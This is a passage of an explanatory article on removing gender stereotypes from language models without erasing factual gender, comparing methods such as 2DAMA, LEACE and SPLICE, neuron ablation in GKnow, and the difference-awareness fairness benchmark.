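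The slopes are also limited because they use the difference between P("he") and P("she"), which shrinks when a model becomes less likely to write either pronoun. If the probabilities fall from 0.40 and 0.05 to 0.20 and 0.025, the difference halves, although "he" is still eight times as likely as "she". Some of the apparent loss of factual gender may therefore be a shift towards other words.

### Translation into German and Czech

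Translation is a useful test because German and Czech nouns often show a person's gender. To translate the earlier WinoBias sentence about a secretary and a physician into German, a translator has to recognize that "her" in "told her" refers to the physician and write "die Ärztin" (the female doctor).

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter translation model based on Llama 2, and tested it on WinoMT, a set of such sentences. The stereotype gap here uses F1 scores for the translated nouns. The male–female gap is positive when the model scores higher on men than on women. chrF measures translation quality by how closely the wording matches a human translation.

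| Language | Method | Stereotype gap | Male–female gap | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 58.1 |
| | DAMA+LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 54.8 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 55.4 |
| Czech | original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 53.8 |
| | DAMA+LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 | 50.1 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 49.9 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 50.4 |

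DAMA+LEACE reduced the stereotype gap but widened the male–female gap, especially in Czech. Something similar happened to feminine pronouns in BERT and ELECTRA. Preserving more factual gender information narrowed the male–female gap in Czech to 7.2 with t = 1. In German, the low threshold restored the original gap, and the high one produced a bias in favour of women.

Small differences between these results deserve little weight, because a second table in the paper gives a German stereotype gap of 14.4, not 22.6, after what appears to be the same edit. The paper reports gaps without the underlying scores, so it is unclear how often the edited models connect a pronoun with the right noun. Every edit lowered the quality of translations from English by about three or four chrF points but barely changed translations into English.

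### Making preservation a condition

Holsteg and colleagues build preservation into the erasure itself. Their method, SPLICE, makes the smallest change to the vectors that satisfies two conditions:

Pb = 0 and Pf = f.

The first condition removes linear correlation with the stereotype, as LEACE does. The second keeps the covariance with factual gender unchanged. If b and f point in the same direction, no P can meet both conditions, because it would have to both erase and keep that direction. If they are merely close, a solution exists but distorts the vectors. When the angle between them is 10 degrees after whitening, the projection can make some vectors almost six times as long.

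The researchers applied the methods to the last layer of three Llama models and used the same kind of profession scores. They measured the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one. A factor of 1 means the score has no effect.

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Factual: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
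| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype and slightly overcorrected. LEACE kept much of the factual effect, even though it does nothing to protect factual gender. SPLICE kept more, and in the two Llama 2 models it made the effect stronger than in the original models. Strengthening the effect may not be desirable, but the results show that a model can lose a measured stereotype and still connect "waitress" with "she".

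These results look much better than those of 2DAMA, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Unlike the slopes, the odds don't change when both pronouns become less likely by the same proportion. Editing only the last layer also leaves the model's earlier processing unchanged. Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

SPLICE doesn't store more information than LEACE. The researchers prove that a new linear classifier trained on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty that keeps its weights small) makes the same predictions with either method. SPLICE has the advantage of leaving factual gender in a form that the model's existing output layer can use. This matters for language models because retraining that layer is usually impractical.

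In another test, on WinoBias, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models, mainly on anti-stereotypical sentences. For this test, it preserved covariance with the correct profession instead of with factual gender. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the projection to labelled answers. The test also doesn't show whether the models still handle gender agreement correctly.

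### Neurons that do both jobs

The formulas assume that factual and stereotypical gender differ at least in direction. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) examined to what extent the same model components produce both. They used 6,992 prompts, some with factual gender ("The sister is nice, isn't") and some with a stereotype ("The nurse is nice, isn't").

The researchers first looked for circuits, small sets of connections inside a model that reproduce at least 80% of its behaviour on a task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for inferring gender from a stereotype fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the prompt stated a pronoun instead. Circuits for factual nouns also worked well on stereotypes. The model therefore seems to use much of the same circuitry for stereotypes and for factual gender.

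They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotypical gender predictions. The table shows the average probability of each kind of answer in Llama 3.1.

| Prompts | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% |
| | opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| | other, such as "person" | 3.4% | 29.2% |
| Factual | expected gender | 91.5% | 79.9% |
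| | opposite gender | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| | other, such as "person" | 1.3% | 7.8% |

The edit lowered the probability of stereotypical answers more than that of factual ones, so it was partly selective. But the model now preferred the wrong gender on 5.5% of the factual prompts, where it had made no errors before. On a benchmark that contains only stereotypes, the edit would look like a success. Veloso and Schütze therefore advise against switching off neurons as the only debiasing method. They found the same overlap in Olmo 7B, but tested only English and fairly small models.

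### When groups should get different answers

A developer can cause the same mistake without editing the model, by telling it to be fair. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a test in which treating groups alike is sometimes wrong. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may consider religion, although most employers may not. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

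Their test has eight parts with 2,000 questions each. Four concern facts, such as law or the share of each group in an occupation, and four depend on values, such as whether a stereotype makes one insult more harmful than another. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. The researchers use two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model chooses the right group.
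- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by itself plus the number of times the model makes a distinction where it shouldn't.

Suppose a model distinguishes between groups in 800 of 1,000 cases where it should and in 200 of 1,000 where it should not. Its difference awareness and contextual awareness are both 0.80. If debiasing cuts these counts to 400 and 50, contextual awareness rises to 0.89, while difference awareness halves to 0.40. A method that makes a model ignore gender could produce the same pattern with pronouns, by removing the unjustified preference for "he" after "The doctor said that" along with the correct one after "The king said that".

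Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then added four published debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models. One instruction stated that using protected characteristics was illegal. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most strongly on questions about values but also on questions of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after the instruction, that neither gender was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum, perhaps because the instructions made the models less likely to refuse both groups.

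These results come from prompting rather than erasure, and they combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics. The researchers also tried the opposite instruction, encouraging models to notice differences. This could raise difference awareness, but the models then made more distinctions where there should be none.
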